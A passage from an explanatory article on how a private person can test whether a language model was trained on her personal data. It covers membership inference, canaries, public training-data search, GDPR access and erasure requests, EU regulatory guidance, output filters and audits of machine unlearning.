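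Researchers have also tried to estimate the rate by running the test on texts from after the cutoff date, but this brings back the problem with WikiMIA. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the difference in dates, but it works only for texts published around that time, and the provider may have copied the website in question a year earlier. Stated cutoff dates are also not always accurate.

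Comparing a published text with versions that its author could have published but did not is more promising, but it can still wrongly suggest that a model trained on the text. Zhang, Das and colleagues illustrate this with *Harry Potter*. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter" than to the same text with "Leo Osborne", because it had trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles that used the name after the books were published.

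The same thing can happen on a small scale with Quistrup's notice. If the model assigns a higher probability to "born in Copenhagen" than to "born in Odense" after her name, it may have learned her birthplace from a race report that repeated it rather than from the notice. This is a serious objection for a publisher that has to prove that one particular article was used. It matters less to Quistrup, because the race report is also personal data about her, but the result still would not show that the provider used the notice.

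Zhang, Das and colleagues' remedy is to plant a canary, a unique random string, before the provider collects the data. The owner of a website draws one string at random from a large set, hides it in the page and keeps a record. Once a model comes out, the tester computes how surprising it finds the planted string and ranks it against the strings that the owner could have drawn but did not. If the model never trained on the planted string, it has no reason to favour it, and every rank is equally likely. For a set of $N$ strings, the chance that the planted one lands among the $k$ least surprising is then at most

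$$\mathrm{FPR}\le\frac{k}{N}$$

If the test ranks a million possible strings and counts a place in the first 10,000 as a positive result, its false positive rate is at most 1%. It doesn't require retraining a model. The string must be meaningless and hidden, so that people don't copy it or write about it.

A canary cannot help with data that a provider has already collected. Nobody planted one in the club's notice in 2016, and adding one now would test only models trained on later copies of the page. The tester also needs a way to score chosen strings, which a chat window does not offer. A poor rank is weak evidence that the model was not trained on the page, because a model may retain nothing of a string that appeared only once in its training data.

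Zhang, Das and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. One is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, which testers can detect when as little as 5% of the training text carries it. No private person writes close to 5% of a large model's training data. The other is long word-for-word extraction, which also works for old texts. It rests on the assumption that a model would almost never output a long, unpredictable passage without having trained on it. But Liu and colleagues found that training on near-copies can also produce a match, so even a long match does not prove that the model trained on a particular page.

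### One person, many short texts

Most of this research tests whole documents or passages of at least a hundred tokens. A person's data rarely comes in that form. Quistrup's birthplace takes up a token or two in a twenty-token notice, her running times are in a table of results, and her employer's name is in a photo caption. A membership test has very little to measure in each of these texts.

Pooling evidence from many passages can help because random errors partly cancel out, while a small, consistent difference between seen and unseen text remains. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) combined scores from individual paragraphs to judge whether a whole document or collection was in the training data. They reported the first successful membership inference on pretrained models using this method.

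Testing many texts together makes membership much easier to detect. Suppose training on a text shifts its score by only a tenth of a standard deviation. At a false positive rate of 1%, a test of one such text would detect membership about 1.3% of the time, barely better than chance. Averaging the scores of 20 texts would raise this to about 3%, and averaging 400 would raise it to about 37%. A newspaper with thousands of articles can supply 400 texts, whereas a physiotherapist might appear on only twenty web pages.

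The calculation also overstates her chances, because it assumes that the texts are independent and that either all or none of them were in the training data. Pages about one person often contain text copied from each other, and a provider may have collected the club's website but not the local newspaper's. She would also need a comparison group of similar pages, about similar people, that were definitely not in the training data. A newspaper could at least hold back some unpublished articles for this purpose.

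Rewording causes a further problem. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrased training text may keep sensitive information but no longer match the original string. If the provider trained on a sentence such as "Our Copenhagen-born physio, Hanne Quistrup, is in on Tuesdays", a correct test of the notice would be negative even though the training data included her birthplace. WikiMem and LMP2 avoid this problem by testing the link between a name and a fact, but they cannot trace that link to a specific text.

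## Searching the training data and asking the provider or a regulator

A membership test only estimates whether a text was in the training data. If the developer has published that data, Quistrup can search it directly.

### Where the training data is public

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes the training data of its OLMo models. The data contains trillions of tokens, so search tools rely on an index that lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of the name "Hanne Quistrup" are next to each other in this list, so a search tool can find and count them in a few dozen steps.

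When a user asks an OLMo model a question, Ai2's OLMoTrace finds parts of the reply that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual ones and shows documents that contain them. Suppose OLMo replies, "Hanne Quistrup is a physiotherapist who was born in Copenhagen." If OLMoTrace highlights only "who was born in Copenhagen", the documents may all be about other people. A match that includes her name would be much more useful.

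A hit proves that the passage is in the indexed data, which establishes membership. Quistrup still has to open the document to check that it is about her and not the lawyer in Aarhus. OLMoTrace only compares text, so a hit does not show that the weights retained anything from the document or that the model used it for the reply. But OLMo's weights are also public, so she can then run a WikiMem-style test of whether the model links the fact to her name.

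Finding nothing under one spelling of her name is only weak evidence that the data doesn't include her. It may contain "Quistrup, Hanne", "H. Quistrup" or a former surname, or a page may give her name in a heading and her birthplace three paragraphs later. Some public collections also mask contact details. Ai2's Dolma replaces many email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders, so a search for her phone number could fail even if the rest of the page is there. She should try every variant of her name, then distinctive phrases that don't include it, such as "treats members at the clubhouse".

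The public can't search the training data of most commercial chatbots. The nearest substitute is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers have used. Anyone can look up a web address in it. If the club's page is in the archive, a provider could easily have obtained it. But developers discard much of Common Crawl before training, so finding the page there doesn't prove that any of them used it.

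### What only the provider can check

A provider that kept its training data can search it by name, web address or similarity to a given text. Similarity search also finds reworded copies. The provider can then use the model's weights to compute the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the notice without interference from a chat filter.

The provider can also compare the notice with similar pages that it randomly held back from training. Suppose it has 1,000 such pages, and the model predicts only four of them better per token than Quistrup's notice. If the notice had also been held back, it would have had about a 0.5% chance of ranking that high. This comparison lets the provider measure the test's false positive rate, which outsiders cannot do, but it doesn't make the test more sensitive.

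All this depends on what the provider kept. In its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, recommends deleting or anonymising personal data as soon as possible. That protects people if the data leaks, but it destroys the record that could have shown whether Quistrup's notice was in it.

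A list of sources would preserve part of that record. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), the draft treats a searchable list of scraped web addresses, with the period of collection, as good practice. If the club's page were on such a list, Quistrup would know that the provider had collected it, though the provider might have filtered it out before training. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but under the official template they have to list only the largest web domains, which are unlikely to include a running club's site.

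### Writing the access request

Besides a copy of her data, Article 15 entitles Quistrup to learn where the data came from, if the provider has that information. A request for "all my data" may bring back only her account details and chat history, so she should ask about each place separately:

- Does the training data contain any of these spellings of my name, or any of these web pages? When did you collect them?
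- What does the model output about me when you run the attached prompts with web search off?
- Do your logs or attached databases contain data about me?
- Do you filter answers that contain my name, and since when?

She should attach the record of her own tests (prompts, full outputs, dates, model version and settings) and say how often each answer appeared, for example "Copenhagen in 35 of 40 new conversations, and in 3 of 40 for an invented woman with a similar name". The provider can then rerun the tests, and will find it harder to dismiss the result as a random error.

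The web addresses also matter legally. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation that cannot identify someone in its data does not have to gather more information just to answer their request, but the person's rights apply again if they supply information that makes identification possible. Even if a provider cannot find everything its model encodes about Quistrup, that does not excuse it from looking up a page whose address she has given it.

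The provider may also redact material to protect other people's rights or trade secrets, and it may take two more months to answer a complex request. It can refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". In March 2026 the EU's Court of Justice held that even a first request may be excessive, for instance when it is made in order to generate a compensation claim. Mondaq's *Weaponising access rights* describes the case, in which a man signed up for an optician's newsletter and requested his data thirteen days later. Quistrup's position is very different if she has documented what a chatbot outputs about her and wants to know where it came from.

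There is little public evidence of how providers respond to access requests. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers containing the person's name only by blocking all information about them. Noyb also complained that OpenAI had not properly answered the access request. This is one side's account of a single case, and it is more than two years old.

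### Whether the weights contain personal data

A provider might also reply that Article 15 does not apply to the model. The Hamburg data protection authority took this position in a 2024 discussion paper, arguing that the weights store no information about any particular person because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only mathematical relations between them. The Danish authority had similarly treated a model as a product of processing personal data rather than as personal data itself.

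A compressed list of patients contains no readable names either, but it is still personal data. A model differs from a compressed file because it returns only a few items, mixed with guesses, while the file returns all its contents exactly. Even so, Hamburg's argument is hard to sustain for a passage that a model reproduces word for word.

Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, authorities must judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data from it and very unlikely that ordinary queries would produce such data. Authorities must consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The provider must document that its model meets both conditions.

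This moves the dispute from how weights store data to what people can get out of them. Simple prompting won't recover a text that a model would almost never reproduce, like most of those Hayes and colleagues examined. But anyone with an account can get a birthplace that the model gives in 35 of 40 conversations. The provider could still argue that the model is guessing, and the results for invented names are direct evidence for or against that.

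The disagreement matters less for false statements such as the invented fraud conviction, because even the Hamburg paper states that people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs. In Staufer and Morehouse's survey, 72% of participants wanted a say over what models associate with their names.

Under the EDPB's July 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping, providers must publish a privacy notice even when they cannot contact people individually, and their duty of accuracy extends to a model's outputs. The draft also suggests letting people opt out before collection begins, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026). If providers accidentally scrape sensitive data, such as health information, they should delete it as soon as they identify it, including on request.

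But according to the draft, "once the model is trained, personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model" (quoted in PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape*, 2026). Its main remedy after training is to filter outputs, though machine unlearning may eventually become an alternative to retraining. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and Reed Smith does not expect a final version before the end of the year.

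The definition of personal data is also in dispute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing it, so that data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. The member states rejected this in the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and negotiations between the institutions could not start until it did. For now, the existing definition applies.

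The member states did back a new clause on AI. Noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation" because it would generally give companies a lawful basis for using personal data in AI. As noyb describes it, the clause concerns whether training is lawful, so it would not remove the right of access. But it could make erasure harder to obtain, because unlawful processing is one of the grounds for demanding erasure.

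### What regulators do in practice

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead supervisor of many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. The commission's report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its AI work from 2021 to 2025, much of which was voluntary talks with companies before they launched a product. This work is separate from its complaint handling and formal inquiries. The report's chapter on AI technologies has sections on transparency and the right to object, but none on access or erasure.

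Such talks can prevent new collection. On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) also reminds people that they can opt out of training. Neither the dropped plans nor the opt-out helps Quistrup find out whether an existing model was trained on a 2016 web page.

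In 2025 the French authority, CNIL, started PANAME, a project with France's cybersecurity agency and other public partners to build a software library for testing whether personal data can be extracted from a model. Common tests would make it easier to compare providers' claims that their models are anonymous. But a model can pass a general test even if it has memorized one particular person's data, so Quistrup would still need someone to run the tests with her name and texts.

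Complaints deal with individual cases. In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his children. The output also included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. Noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb pointed out that the false link might still be in the model.

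### Checking a claimed erasure

A provider that agrees to erase someone's data might remove a page from the training data, block the person's name in the chatbot's answers or change the model's weights. Removing the page affects only models trained later. Blocking the name can stop the chatbot from answering about that person the same day, but it doesn't change the model.

ChatGPT users saw such a block in late 2024, when the chatbot stopped responding whenever it was about to output certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had earlier falsely linked to a bribery conviction. Another was David Mayer, a name many people share, which OpenAI said a tool had flagged by mistake. Users of OpenAI's developer interface could still get answers containing the blocked names.

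The law firm blog Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) objects to treating such filters as a remedy. A search engine can remove a result for one person, who can then check that it is gone, whereas a filter leaves the data in the weights and only stops it from showing. This objection understates what a filter can do for someone like Holmen, since the harm came from people reading the statement. But a filter in the chat window gives no protection if the same model is available elsewhere without it, or once the weights are public.

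Quistrup can look for a filter by repeating her original prompts in both the chat window and a developer interface. She should also ask about Birthe Lodskov, the invented person she uses as a control, and ask questions that describe Quistrup without naming her. If the chatbot breaks off at "Hanne Quistrup" but discusses Lodskov normally, a filter is the likely explanation. If it only stops answering "Copenhagen", she learns less, because even with no such answer in 40 independent attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 7% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

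Properly erasing the data would mean retraining the model without it, which is too expensive for each request. Unlearning methods instead adjust the trained model's weights to remove the influence of chosen texts. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tested how much of that influence remains. They took models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned on profiles of invented authors, and tried to remove some of the profiles with five unlearning methods.

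They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to detect whether a text was one of those the model was supposed to forget. They compared each model before and after unlearning, using the relation

$$I(Y;B)=I_{\text{uniq}}^{B}+I_{\cap}$$

$Y$ records whether a text was on the list to forget, and $B$ is the original model's internal activity. The left side is the information $B$ carries about $Y$. The first term on the right is the part found only in the original model, which unlearning has removed. The second is the part both models still share, which Goel and colleagues call residual knowledge. They estimate it by training one classifier on each model and pushing the two to make the same predictions. If half the texts are on the list, the maximum is 1 bit.

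The results for Gemma, an open model from Google, show why checking outputs is not enough. A higher output score means the model behaves more like one retrained without the texts.

| Method | Output score | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| NPO | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Retraining without the texts | 1.00 (by definition) | 0.003 |

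NPO did better than RMU when judged by outputs, but it left more than three times as much residual knowledge. The near-zero figure for retraining is an important control, because if the classifiers had only picked up differences in subject matter between the two groups of texts, they should have found them in the retrained model too.

Models with more residual knowledge also tended to be more vulnerable to attacks that bring back forgotten content, such as further training on a few harmless texts. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues made a Llama model decline questions that their classifiers flagged as risky. For RMU, this raised the output score from 0.72 to 0.83 without any further change to the weights, so a provider could improve its score on such a test just by adding a filter.

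The audit detects traces of whole texts, and a trace does not mean that anyone could recover a particular birthplace. Goel and colleagues tested only English texts and fine-tuned models, so the figures may not apply to a web page that a provider used once in its main training run. Because the method gives a lower bound on the information left behind, a high reading is good evidence that erasure failed, but a reading near zero does not prove that it succeeded.

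Quistrup cannot run this audit on a commercial chatbot, because the audit requires the model's internal activity from before and after the change. A regulator could ask the provider for both, if the provider has kept the old version.
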